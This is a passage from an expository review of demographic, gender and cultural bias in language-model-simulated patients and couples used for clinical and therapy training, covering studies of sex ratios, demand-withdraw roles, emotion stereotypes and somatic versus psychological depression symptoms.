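| High blood pressure | 10.3 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 7.5 | 20.2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Hepatitis B | 11.6 | 27.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Minorities' share of Qwen's patients was roughly two to three times the real figure, while Baichuan's patients included no minorities. Education varied as widely. People with little education make up 45.5% of Chinese diabetes patients, but they were 84.1% of Ernie's and 14.9% of Qwen's. A school that switched from one of these models to another without changing its prompt could go from poorly educated Han patients to graduates, a fifth of them from minorities. An instruction such as "include more minority patients" would make Baichuan's patients more representative but Qwen's less so.

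Skewed sex ratios appear in smaller open models too. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* had seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families write health records for 20 diseases. In the larger models' records, the sex ratio differed significantly from the real one for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The usual exceptions were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each occur in only one sex. Two of the smallest models seemed less biased, but mainly because so many of their records were invalid. An audit should therefore report how many outputs it discarded.

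*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies, published up to May 2026, in which language models wrote clinical cases, exam questions or simulation scenarios. Only eight assessed bias in any form, and only three compared the generated patients with real disease statistics. Two of those three appear to be the studies by Zack and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so the review adds little independent evidence about how generated patients compare with real ones. In the third, the first prompts produced highly stereotyped racial assignments, and a technique called self-prompting changed the racial mix but did not make it match reality.

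Other studies in the review found problems that counting men and women would not reveal. A set of scenarios about elderly patients included few Indigenous or LGBTQ people and took place mostly in hospitals and primary care offices. Elsewhere, reviewers noticed that some names did not fit the patient's stated ethnicity and that some pairings of traits with occupations were stereotyped.

Expert review was by far the most common check, used in 56 of the 72 studies, but 29 of the studies generated ten cases or fewer. A model that produces 65% men would typically produce six or seven men in ten cases, which no reviewer would find odd.

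### The cast and the performance

Everything so far concerns which patients appear. How a patient behaves once the conversation begins is a separate matter, and a little probability notation shows why:

P(sex and dialogue | case) = P(sex | case) × P(dialogue | sex, case)

The left side is the probability that a given case produces a woman who talks in a certain way. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model makes the patient a woman, so an error there distorts the sex ratio. The second is the probability that a patient of that sex talks that way, so an error there distorts how the patients behave. Either factor can be wrong while the other is right. A simulator could produce nine men with heart failure for every woman and play each of them faithfully, or it could produce a realistic sex ratio but give the patients stereotyped behaviour.

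Designers can correct a skewed mix of patients by choosing the patients' sex and age themselves, as *VERA-MH* (2026) does by assigning them at random. This does not correct bias in how the model plays those patients. Finding that bias requires comparing what patients of different groups say, as Keough (2026) does for psychiatric symptoms in *PsychBench*.

An audit that pools all patients can also make a skewed sex ratio look like an inaccurate portrayal of symptoms. Suppose that 40% of real women and 20% of real men with some illness report nausea, and that the illness is equally common in both. In a balanced group, 30% would report it. If the model makes 90% of the patients men and plays everyone accurately, the figure falls to 22%. The model then seems to underplay nausea, although its only fault is inventing too few women.

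A skewed mix of patients matters even if the men and women answer identically, because students may question them differently. In *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, 105 students examined a standardized patient with the same written case, played by a man for some and a woman for others. Of the students who saw a man, 74% asked about alcohol, compared with 55% of those who saw a woman. Students who practise mostly on male patients have fewer chances to notice that they question women differently.

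In a project presented in Edinburgh in July 2025, researchers at St Andrews had GPT-4 play the patient for a student practising history-taking. They based the scenarios on areas where the medical literature shows that men and women receive unequal care. In most scenarios the mix of genders differed significantly from the expected one, but the histories that men and women gave did not differ significantly. The team also tried a method for making the patients more diverse, with some success.

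This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can generate an unrepresentative mix of patients and still give men and women similar histories. It is encouraging, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equality unless the test was large enough to detect one. The model is also old now.

A slant is least likely to show in the content of a patient's history. When a prompt states the main symptoms, how long they have lasted and what drugs the patient takes, any model that follows instructions will repeat them for a man or a woman. The model has more freedom in how the patient talks. A male and a female version of a patient named Dana could both report two months of bad sleep. One might say it flatly and ask for sleeping pills, while the other worries aloud about being a burden and mentions the children's dinner. A checklist of symptoms would score the two as identical,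 despite the difference in tone and gender role.

Identical histories for men and women can also be wrong. Krieger and colleagues note that women with heart disease often have less "classic" symptoms, which doctors can mistake for anxiety. A simulator that gave every heart attack patient the same crushing chest pain would pass a test for equal histories, but students using it would get no practice at recognizing less typical presentations.

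## Gender roles and conflict in simulated couples

A language model can bring more assumptions about gender to a simulated couple than to a single patient, because it has to portray how two people treat each other. Gender roles can shape who complains, who goes quiet and who apologizes. The couples-therapy simulator by Wang and colleagues is a good one to examine for such assumptions because the researchers published its prompts in full.

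### How the simulated couple works

The clients, Alex and Jordan, are two GPT-4o mini agents with fixed roles in the demand-withdraw pattern. Alex's persona "pressures, nags, criticizes, demands" and escalates quickly. Jordan falls silent, gets defensive, resists apologizing and answers with sarcasm. The trainee types, and the partners reply in text and synthetic speech.

A controller divides the session into six stages. After each remark by the therapist, the language model receives the latest messages and a list of the stages so far, and labels the current stage. This label sets each partner's instructions. While the couple is raising problems, Alex must give detailed examples of what Jordan did wrong, and Jordan must minimize them, complain in return or shut down. During escalation, Alex uses phrases like "you always" and "you never" and presses for immediate answers, while Jordan retreats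 further or counter-attacks. In the enactment stage, named after a technique in which the therapist has partners speak directly to each other, Alex softens and both begin to share their feelings.

In the two stages of open conflict, an accusation makes the partners stop talking to the therapist and argue with each other. They argue for three turns in the problem-raising stage and five in the escalation stage, unless the therapist interrupts.

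Fixed rules can override the controller. The couple can't escalate in the first five turns. If they are still only raising problems at turn seven, the software starts a fight, and after two consecutive turns of escalation it moves them on to de-escalation. Wang and colleagues added such rules after a pilot with five therapists, in which the fighting sometimes lasted so long that the couple never reached the later stages. As a result, the fight ends on schedule however skilful the therapist's remarks are.

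Each partner also has one emotion per stage, which the trainee sees in the avatar's colour and hears in its voice. The researchers examined seven real therapy sessions, and the table lists each stage's emotions and the number of those sessions in which the stage occurred.

| Stage | Real sessions (of 7) | Alex | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 5 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Problem raising | 7 | Sad | Anxious |
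| Escalation | 5 | Angry | Sad |
| De-escalation | 4 | Hopeful | Cautious |
| Enactment | 5 | Vulnerable | Open |
| Wrap-up | 7 | Relieved | Calm |

Two of the seven real couples never escalated, but the rules make it hard for a simulated couple to avoid a fight if the session lasts long enough. This makes sense for practice, since every trainee should get to handle a fight. It also means a hundred sessions with Alex and Jordan would be much more alike than sessions with a hundred real couples.

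### What the therapists' ratings measured

Twenty-one licensed therapists each spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 minutes with a simpler version, in random order and without knowing which was which. The simpler agents had the same names, scenarios and voices, but their prompts contained only the scenario and the fact that they were members of a couple in therapy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the therapists rated the full system's overall realism at 4.16 and the simpler one's at 2.71. They also expected the full system to be more useful for training novices (3.95 against 2.62).

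Wang and colleagues then measured role fidelity by having GPT-4o judge whether Alex behaved as the demander and Jordan as the withdrawer in each of their turns. The characters did so in 70.7% of turns (376 of 532) in the full system, compared with 4.9% (16 of 329) in the simpler one.

Neither result measures bias. The therapists rated how plausible each case was, and each therapist saw only two, so they could not have noticed if, for example, every demanding partner complained about housework.

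Role fidelity measures how well the dialogue follows the persona. The judge model received a description of Alex as someone who criticizes and demands, and checked whether a reply matched it. An Alex who nagged in a clichéd way would always pass. The simpler agents failed this test, but they had not been assigned these roles. They would have failed even if they had shown a perfect demand-withdraw pattern in which Jordan demanded and Alex withdrew.

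Such a reversal was probably rare, because the therapists saw little of the pattern in any form. They rated its presence in the simpler version at 1.46 out of 5, where 1 meant "not at all". When told only that one partner had had an affair or was severely depressed, GPT-4o mini played a couple who hardly pursued or avoided each other. The conflict in this simulator seems to come mostly from the designers' instructions. Inherited bias could still affect what Alex complains about, what Jordan finds hard to say and how they make up, but the researchers didn't analyse the transcripts for that.

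### Whose idea of a couple

Wang and colleagues warn of Western-centric assumptions in their agents and attribute them to the foundation model. Their description of how they built the system suggests several other sources.

The six stages came from the research literature and from interviews with two therapists, a psychologist in the United States and a supervisor of psychotherapists at a university-affiliated hospital in China. The therapist in China reviewed and confirmed the stages, but the two therapists' agreement may reflect shared training as much as any similarity between American and Chinese couples. Both list emotionally focused therapy, which traces a couple's quarrels to unmet needs for closeness and security, and both practise interpersonal therapy.

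The seven real sessions provide only modest support. Two researchers marked up the transcripts, which total 1,621 turns, and found the demand-withdraw pattern in five of the seven. They were looking for stages they already had in mind, so they could confirm that these stages occur but were less likely to discover a different way to divide up a session. Wang and colleagues don't report where the seven couples came from.

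Of the 21 therapists who rated the couple, 20 practised in Delaware or nearby states and the other in Ontario. The published table of participants lists their licences, specialties and years of experience but not their gender or ethnicity. Their ratings are decent evidence that Alex and Jordan resemble couples who see therapists in that region, but no evidence about couples in Karachi or Taipei.

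The theory behind the simulator assumes that a couple gets better by voicing feelings, and this is probably the simulator's strongest assumption. The controller moves the session to enactment when one partner tells the other about hurt, fear, loneliness or a need for closeness. Jordan's instructions likewise move from silence and reserve at the start to openness at the end. A partner who makes amends by taking over the night shifts with the baby without saying anything about it would not trigger the move to enactment.

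*Silence as relational adaptation*, an article about marriages between Chinese and Western partners, instead interprets silence as a strategy the Chinese partners use to adapt to the relationship. It contrasts the Western emphasis on explicit emotional intimacy with a traditional Chinese view of marriage as part of a wide network of relatives. It also cites research on Chinese-American marriages in which in-laws, spending habits and raising children were among the main subjects of conflict. Relatives play no part in either scenario used to test the simulator. Such broad contrasts describe traditions better than particular couples, but they show that the simulator's idea of progress is one of several.

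*Current theories and epistemologies of couple communication center White American modes of interaction* (Williamson, 2025) argues that the research such simulators draw on has a similar slant. Researchers in the field usually videotape partners discussing a set topic and count behaviours such as criticism or support. Early studies of this kind found behaviours that distinguished happy couples from unhappy ones. *A cross-cultural examination of the relation of marital communication behavior to marital satisfaction* examined whether the same behaviours matter as much across cultures, using American couples, Pakistani couples and Pakistani immigrants to the United States. Good communication went with a happier marriage in all three groups, but the link was strongest among the Americans. A simulator in which better communication reliably helps the couple may therefore portray Pakistani couples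 less accurately, though a correlation can't show how much therapy would help either group.

None of these assumptions depends on GPT-4o mini. The model's own assumptions matter where the instructions leave something open, such as gender.

### Two partners without a gender

The prompts don't specify Alex's or Jordan's gender. Both names are common for either sex, and the prompts avoid "he" and "she". This keeps the designers from writing a nagging wife or a sulking husband into the case, and it lets the same script be used for a same-sex couple. The model or the trainee can still assign either partner a gender during the conversation.

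GPT-4o mini might write Alex as a woman, because English speakers say "nag" mostly of women and writers often label the whole pattern "wife demand, husband withdraw". If the model has learned this association, it might give Alex complaints stereotypical of wives without ever writing "she". The dialogue might not reveal this, because arguing partners call each other "you".

Trainees will usually picture a man or a woman too, and the simulator may influence which, because synthetic voices tend to sound male or female. The published voice prompts set the mood and pace of each partner's speech but don't mention gender, so the chosen voice could suggest one unintentionally. The survey also had no question about which gender the therapists had pictured. A therapist who took Alex for a woman might have found her behaviour more realistic, or less reasonable, than one who took Alex for a man, and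 the averages would not show this difference.

Leaving gender out also makes simulated couples less useful for teaching, because some real couples fight about gender roles, such as who gave up a career or whose job it is to remember the school forms. To simulate these fights, designers need to know how men and women actually differ in conflict. Otherwise they can rely only on the model's assumptions.

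### Who demands and who withdraws in real couples

Psychologists have studied the demand-withdraw pattern since well before language models, including in an influential 1990 study of gender and social structure by Andrew Christensen and Christopher Heavey. Psychologists have largely debated two explanations. One is that women and men bring different habits or wishes to a relationship, for instance that women want more closeness and men more independence. The other is that the roles depend on who wants change. A partner who is content with how things are has little to gain from discussing them, so the discontented partner presses and the contented one avoids the subject. If wives are more often discontented, they will more often be the demanders, even if husbands in their position would behave the same way.

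*Gender and Conflict Structure in Marital Interaction*, a 1993 replication and extension, separated the two explanations by varying which spouse wanted a change. Each of 29 married couples had two videotaped discussions, one about a change the husband wanted in his wife and one about a change she wanted in him. Wives demanded more and husbands withdrew more when they discussed the change the wife wanted, but the spouses did not differ when they discussed the change the husband wanted.

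A combination of the two explanations would fit this result, but neither fits alone. If only gender mattered, wives would have demanded more on both topics, and if only the wish for change mattered, husbands would have demanded more on theirs. If both matter, they would both lead the wife to demand more on her topic, but they would work in opposite directions on the husband's topic and might roughly cancel out. With only 29 couples, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference on the husbands' topics.

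The choice of topic can therefore create or hide a gender difference. If wives are the demanders in 70% of discussions about their own topics and 50% of discussions about their husbands' topics, a study that takes three quarters of its topics from wives will find that wives demand in 65% of discussions. The figure will be 55% if three quarters of the topics come from husbands, even though the couples behave the same way.

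Tests of gender differences in couple conflict often assume that each partner cares more than the other about the topic chosen for them. In *Relative importance of conflict topics for within-couple tests*, Crenshaw and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed had made sure this was true. In two sets of data, the assumption failed in a third of the discussions, and the failures strongly affected tests of who demands and who withdraws. Older findings about demanding wives therefore call for some caution, even when the researchers observed the couples directly.

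People outside the United States also report the pattern. Christensen, Eldridge and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-Cultural Consistency of the Demand/Withdraw Interaction Pattern in Couples*, surveyed 363 people in Brazil, Italy, Taiwan and the United States. Across the four countries, people who reported more demand-withdraw behaviour were less satisfied with their relationships. Participants reported a demanding woman and a withdrawing man significantly more often than the reverse. Couples who differed more in how much closeness they wanted also reported more demand-withdraw behaviour. These findings rely on self-reports, and someone who believes that women nag may remember arguments that way.

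Pakistani and American couples differed in how they made demands and withdrew in a 2006 study by Uzma Rehman and Amy Holtzworth-Munroe, summarized by the teaching website Themantic Education. The researchers gave questionnaires to American couples in Indianapolis, Pakistani couples in Islamabad and Pakistani immigrants in the United States, and observed each couple in a short discussion. Pakistani wives were more likely than American wives to make their demands unassertively, for example by pleading, and American wives were more likely to make them aggressively. Pakistani wives also withdrew more than American wives, while American husbands withdrew more than Pakistani husbands. The researchers explained these differences by power. A wife with little power may do better with an indirect request, and a husband with a lot of power has less reason to withdraw when his wife asks for something.

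These comparisons are of wives with wives and husbands with husbands, so they show that the usual American roles are less typical in Pakistani marriages, not that the roles are reversed there. They are still evidence against the idea that women demand and men withdraw because of a fixed difference between the sexes, as Rehman and Holtzworth-Munroe also concluded.

Even in the United States, the roles may be more equal than in the stereotype. Themantic Education also quotes a 2009 study by Lauren Papp and colleagues, in which demanding husbands with withdrawing wives were as common at home as the reverse. One possible reason other studies differ is that couples at home argue about whatever is bothering either partner, whereas in a laboratory researchers have to pick the topic.

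A faithful simulation would have to reflect all this. With American couples, women would more often be the demanders when the disputed change is one they want, and the roles would be much more even when it is one their husbands want. Pakistani wives would press less openly than American ones and retreat more. A simulator that always made the demander a woman would be wrong, but one that assigned the roles by coin toss would miss the effect of the topic. (Most of this research compares wives with husbands, so it is little help with same-sex couples.)

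Alex and Jordan don't follow these rules, since Alex is the demander whatever the dispute. This is realistic enough in the scenario about Jordan's depression, because Alex presumably wants Jordan to change. In the other scenario, Alex has had an affair, and Jordan is "devastated, angry, and uncertain" and doubts Alex's honesty. One would expect Jordan to press for answers and Alex to dodge them. Instead, the prompts have Alex list Jordan's faults and Jordan shut down, and they don't include anger among Jordan's emotions at any stage, although the scenario calls Jordan angry. Some unfaithful partners do go on the attack, but here the roles don't depend on who has been hurt. Adding a realistic mix of men and women to the prompts would not fix this.

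Simulated couples can in principle be compared with real ones. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of Qwen3-32B agents from questionnaires that real couples had filled in, and had them act out turning points such as a relocation or a talk about becoming exclusive. A model given the simulated scenes predicted with 64.4% accuracy whether 101 real couples would still be together two years later, compared with 48.5% when it saw only the personas.

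That is a harder test than asking therapists whether a couple seems realistic. But a simulation can predict a breakup without reproducing how the two people argue, and Yue and colleagues report no separate results by gender or culture. Their main analysis also rests on a cultural assumption, because it counts a couple as improved if they went from dating or engagement to marriage and as stagnant if their status stayed the same. Two people who are happy together and don't want to marry would count as stagnant.

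### Anger and sadness

A model may attribute different emotions to men and women, as well as different roles in an argument. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) tested this with five models that are now old: GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They used 7,586 short descriptions of events from a survey of people in 37 countries. For each one, they told the model to take the role of a man or a woman and name, in one word, the main emotion it would feel.

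The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women. They answered "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. They answered "pride" mostly as men, and "joy" and "fear" more often as women. All five models showed this pattern to different degrees. Llama 2 70B had the largest difference on anger, answering it 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral and GPT-4 showed smaller differences.

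These numbers may exaggerate the models' leanings. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which can turn a slight preference into a uniform one, as with GPT-4-mini's many patients named John Smith. Even so, the models often gave the man and the woman the same emotion. When the man was angry, the woman was too in 53% of cases.

The people who described the events had also said what they felt, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues could check the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B. This time the model had to choose from the survey's seven emotions. The table shows how often it recognized a reported emotion, and how often it was right when it named that emotion.

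| Emotion and role | Reported cases it recognized | Its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, as a man | 93% | 51% |
| Anger, as a woman | 49% | 81% |
| Sadness, as a man | 88% | 85% |
| Sadness, as a woman | 98% | 46% |

When playing a man, the model correctly identified nearly all the events that had caused anger, but it also attributed anger to many events that had caused something else. When playing a woman, it missed half the anger and attributed sadness to far too many events. If the difference reflected how real men and women feel, the model's mistakes should not have been so lopsided.

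The survey asked respondents for situations in which they had felt each of the seven emotions, so men and women contributed roughly the same mix by design. The comparison can therefore show that the model misreads events, but not how often men and women get angry in everyday life. A designer who wanted simulated husbands and wives to get angry at realistic rates would need other data.

One of the events, "When I had a serious argument with a dear person," could easily come up in couples therapy. Llama 2 7B attributed anger to a man, explaining that his natural instinct would be to defend himself. It attributed sadness to a woman and wrote of loss and distance. The woman who had described the argument reported anger. A simulated wife who responded with sadness would be believable, and a trainee would have no reason to suspect that the woman behind the case had been angry.

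### Inferring gender from circumstances

Such expectations can arise even when a persona doesn't mention gender, because other details can suggest it. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) studied which details do. They took the social history from 958 French clinical notes, which included facts such as a patient's job, housing, marital status and drinking. Many French words mark gender, so they reduced the notes to neutral lists, for example by writing a nurse's occupation as both "infirmier" (male) and "infirmière" (female). They then had nine open models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, predict each patient's gender from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

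The researchers summed up each model with a bias score:

bias score = ± √(average of (answer − 4)²)

The sign shows whether the answers leaned male (+) or female (−) overall. Llama 3.1 8B scored +2.25 and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored +1.65, so both leaned male, the smaller one more confidently. Smaller models were generally more confident, and three medical models scored slightly higher than the general models they were adapted from.

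Squaring removes the direction of each answer, so a model that answers 6, 6, 6 and 2 gets the same score, +2, as one that answers 6 every time. Even a model that guessed every patient correctly and with full confidence would get the maximum of 3, since slightly more than half the patients were men. The score is therefore useful for measuring how readily a model guesses at all, but it doesn't measure how wrong the model is.

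When guessing patients' gender from the notes, most of the models linked manual workers with men, and clerical and service employees and homemakers with women. They also tended to take retired patients for men and students for women, and several associated smoking and drinking with men. Being married or in a relationship strongly influenced the guesses of only one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Nine young people at a French university who guessed from 100 of the same notes showed some of the same associations, though four of them mostly gave answers near "uncertain".

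Some of these guesses are statistically reasonable, since more men than women do manual work. They cause problems in a simulator when the model treats a likely gender as certain and bases the rest of the character on it. Alex and Jordan have no jobs in their published scenarios, so the model has few such clues to their gender. But trainers can edit the scenarios. If someone adds that Jordan stays at home with the children, the model may start to play Jordan as a woman with stereotypically female emotions, even though nobody has mentioned gender.

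It is hard to predict how stating a character's gender would affect GPT-4o mini's portrayal, because the stereotypes conflict. Making Alex a woman would fit the stereotype of the demanding wife but go against those of the angry man and the sad woman. The model might follow the instruction to be angry and play her as it would a man, soften her anger into hurt, or make her anger shriller than a man's. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked for single emotions and Ngo and colleagues for a number, so neither study can settle this. A test would need to simulate the same couple in the same dispute with the genders swapped.

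## Culture and the symptoms simulated patients report

Depressed patients may tell a doctor about emotional symptoms, such as sadness and hopelessness, or somatic ones, such as headaches and poor sleep. Psychiatrists have long reported that patients in some East Asian settings tend to mention somatic symptoms first, while many Western patients start with emotional ones. A language model that learned about depression mostly from Western text might make its Chinese patients describe their symptoms the way Americans do. A model could also exaggerate the cultural difference and produce Chinese patients who never mention sadness.

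### What depressed patients complain of

*Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013) traces the debate to a field study by the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman. He examined 100 Chinese patients with neurasthenia, a diagnosis then common in China that centred on fatigue, poor sleep and aches. By American criteria, 87 of them had some form of depression. Only 9% complained of depressed mood, while 90% complained of headaches, 78% of insomnia and 73% of dizziness.

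*Do the Chinese somatize depression?* (Parker, Cheah and Roy, 2001) compared Malaysian Chinese outpatients with Australians of European descent. When asked for their main complaint, 60% of the Malaysian Chinese patients and 13% of the Australians named a somatic symptom.

The usual explanation is stigma. Where mental illness brings shame on a person or a family, it is safer to complain of tiredness than of despair. Norms about showing emotion may have a similar effect, and in some places patients are also more likely to get treatment if they report a physical symptom. All these explanations concern what patients choose to tell a doctor, so a patient who mentions only headaches may still feel sad.

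### How far the contrast holds

Whether Chinese patients report more somatic symptoms than Canadian patients depends heavily on how they are asked. Dere and colleagues analyzed data from 175 outpatients in Changsha and 107 in Toronto. The Chinese patients had reported more somatic symptoms in interviews but not on a questionnaire. In the open-ended part of the interview, the difference shrank markedly after adjusting for demographics. The difference was clear only when an unfamiliar clinician asked a structured set of questions.

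Dere and colleagues also describe a study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries that found a similar balance of somatic and psychological symptoms in every country. The complaint patients came in with did vary, and patients at walk-in clinics were more likely to present a bodily symptom than those who saw their regular doctor.

Dere and colleagues then compared individual symptoms in the Changsha and Toronto interviews. Chinese patients volunteered depressed mood about as often as Canadians did. Fewer Chinese patients than Canadians mentioned fatigue unprompted (21% against 28%), but the difference was not significant. Some somatic symptoms were clearly more common in Toronto: weight gain (16% against 2%), increased appetite (11% against 1%) and oversleeping (18% against 6%).

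Other studies also don't fit the simple contrast well. In *Are American psychiatric outpatients more depressed than Chinese outpatients?*, Hurwicz, Yamamoto and colleagues found that 99 Taiwanese patients scored higher than 97 American patients on both somatic symptoms and depression. In *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*, participants from mainland China used more emotion words than somatic words (49% against 18%) to describe an episode of illness.

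Saying that Chinese patients "somatize" depression assumes that depression is really a matter of mood and that reporting bodily symptoms instead needs explaining. Dere and colleagues point out that one could as well study "Western psychologization". In both their data and Parker's, the groups differed more, and more consistently, in psychological symptoms than in somatic ones.

A realistic set of simulated patients would therefore differ moderately by culture in which symptoms they mention first, with a great deal of overlap between groups, and the difference would shrink when the trainee asked directly about mood. This pattern is much harder to simulate than a blanket rule that Chinese patients report bodily symptoms.

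### A test with six nationalities

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether language models reproduce the clinical pattern. They told each model that it was a person with depression from a Western country (the United States, Canada or Australia) or an Eastern one (Japan, China or India). The model then chose its symptoms from a list of 14, five somatic and nine psychological.

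The researchers also varied the number of symptoms the model could choose (one, three or five) and whether the prompt only stated the nationality or also told the model to think carefully about its cultural background. They ran each of the six combinations 100 times per country on each model. They tried six models, but one built for mental health never gave a valid answer. The other five were GPT-4o and four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 7B and a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

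Their measure, which they call cultural alignment, is a subtraction:

alignment = P(somatic, Eastern persona) − P(somatic, Western persona)

P(somatic) is the share of chosen symptoms that were somatic, averaged over the three countries in each group. The alignment score is P(somatic) for the Eastern group minus P(somatic) for the Western group, and a positive score matches the clinical pattern. When GPT-4o chose one symptom and the prompt told it to consider its culture, 73% of the Eastern personas' choices were somatic, compared with 38% of the Western personas', which gives an alignment score of 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35.

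That was by far the best result in English. Only three of the 30 settings had a positive score, and the other two scored 0.08 and 0.04. In the published averages, 12 settings show no difference and 15 show a slight difference in the wrong direction.

In most of the three-choice results, the somatic share was within 0.02 of one third whatever the nationality, mainly because the models ranked the symptoms in much the same order for every country. Across all the English settings, they chose fatigue 62% of the times they could have, depressed mood 59%, loss of interest 39%, sleep disturbance 15%, and suicidal thoughts almost never. Only fatigue is somatic among the top three, so a model that always picks those three gets a somatic share of one third.

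Removing the nationality changed little. The symptoms chosen by a "person with depression" resembled those chosen by the Western and Eastern personas about equally. These choices don't suggest that a patient with no stated background is Western by default, although questionnaires about values have pointed to such a default.

Sakai and colleagues also reversed the task by naming a symptom and asking which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. Only 4 of 40 English settings matched the clinical pattern. In 31, the model favoured the same country for both kinds of symptom.

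### What the score can and can't measure

The symptom list limits what the models could show. Its somatic items are fatigue, sleep disturbance, changes in weight or appetite, agitation and genitourinary symptoms. It omits pain, as well as the headaches and dizziness that most of Kleinman's patients complained of. The models chose fatigue most often, a symptom that Chinese and Canadian patients volunteered about equally. The item on weight and appetite covers gains as well as losses, and gains were more common in Toronto. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that their somatic category is broad and that the list comes from an American diagnostic manual.

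The clinical standard is also weaker for some countries than for others. The evidence on China comes from patients, but for Japan the researchers cite a study of college women, and for India a study of which symptoms psychiatrists consider important. Averaging results across the three countries could hide a model's good performance on one of them.

A higher score isn't always better, either. The same subtraction for the main complaints of Parker's patients gives 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47. A model would get the maximum score of 1 if every Eastern persona chose a somatic symptom and no Western persona did, but that would be a stereotype, because it would leave out the 40% of Malaysian Chinese patients whose main complaint wasn't somatic. The measure is good at detecting when a model makes no distinction, but it doesn't set a score above which the distinction becomes a caricature.

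In English, Llama chose worthlessness and guilt significantly more often for Eastern personas in all six settings. A designer who checked only for missing somatic symptoms would overlook this separate error.

Finally, four of the five models were small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The newer models in *The Average Patient*, including GPT-5.2, still gave patients overly uniform symptoms, so the fixed ranking may well persist. But that study did not vary nationality, and Sakai and colleagues' question still seems untested on 2026 models.

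### The language of the prompt

Sakai and colleagues repeated the test with the Eastern personas' prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. For each model, the table shows how many of the six settings had a positive alignment score in each condition and how many scored higher than in English.

| Model | Positive in English | Positive in local language | Higher in local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
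| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B imitation) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 3 | 15 | 15 |

Only the DeepSeek model's improvement was statistically significant. GPT-4o got worse in every setting. In the worked example, the somatic share for its Eastern personas fell from 73% to 51%, which reduced the alignment from 0.35 to 0.13.

Even the DeepSeek result is hard to interpret, because the Western personas were still prompted in English. A model that picks more somatic symptoms whenever the prompt is in Chinese, whoever it is playing, would score well on this test without distinguishing Chinese patients from American ones. Checking for this would require also prompting the model in Chinese to play an American patient.

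Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, used this kind of design for a different task. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. The message was in English or Chinese, and the prompt told the model to answer like someone from the United States or China. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist.

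Language and nationality had separate effects. GPT-4o's average rating for recommending a therapist was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the stated country made no significant difference. Its depression ratings varied by only a point or two, but Chinese-language prompts lowered them slightly while a Chinese background raised them slightly. DeepSeek-V3 rated the friend's depression at about 63 in English and at exactly 40 every time in Chinese. These results come from a single short message, and the model was judging someone else's distress, but they show that the language of a prompt can't be used as a proxy for the patient's nationality.

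Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, studied stigma, the usual explanation for somatic complaints. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B questionnaires about mental illness in Chinese and in English. Chinese prompts produced more stigmatizing answers on nearly all of them. On the questionnaire about shame at seeking help, for example, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

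GPT-4o's Eastern personas chose fewer somatic symptoms in their local languages than in English in all six of the settings that Sakai and colleagues tried. This seems to conflict with the theory about people, which predicts more bodily complaints where there is more stigma. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether models follow the theory, but designers shouldn't assume that a model that expresses stigma will also produce the symptoms that go with it.

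Xu and Hu also had the models judge the severity of depression in social media posts. The models underestimated it more often in Chinese than in English. A test that uses a model to rate Chinese-speaking simulated patients could therefore underestimate how ill they are. However, the Chinese posts were translated from English, and translation can weaken the emotion in a text, which may explain part of the difference.

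### From a list to a conversation

The format of a question can greatly change which symptoms a simulated patient reports, and patients in conversation don't choose from a list. When models could choose at most five of 14 symptoms, they almost never chose suicidal thoughts. Yet most of the patients with a one-line persona in *The Average Patient* reported them when the models filled in a whole depression questionnaire. The models and prompts differed, but so did the task, because a short list forces a ranking while a questionnaire covers every symptom. People's answers also depend on the format, as they did for the patients in Changsha and Toronto.

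Simulating a dialogue also involves deciding when the patient discloses each symptom. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes disclosure depend on trust, as Mohta and colleagues do. Each item in the client's profile has a trust threshold, so the client may soon mention difficulty getting out of bed but reveal a childhood rejection only much later. Such a simulator could play a patient who first reports headaches and admits to sadness after gaining some trust in the doctor, which is closer to the clinical findings than a patient who feels no sadness.

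Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, come nearest to a direct test in dialogue. They took 12 English personas with depression of different severities and changed only the nationality and language to create Mandarin-speaking Chinese, Hindi-speaking Indian and Bengali-speaking Bangladeshi versions of each. GPT-4o mini, as the therapist, held five short sessions with each of the 48 patients. Five model judges (language models used to rate dialogues) then read the sessions of two patients at a time, covering 66 pairs per language, and decided which patient was more depressed. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, excluding ties.

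| Model judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
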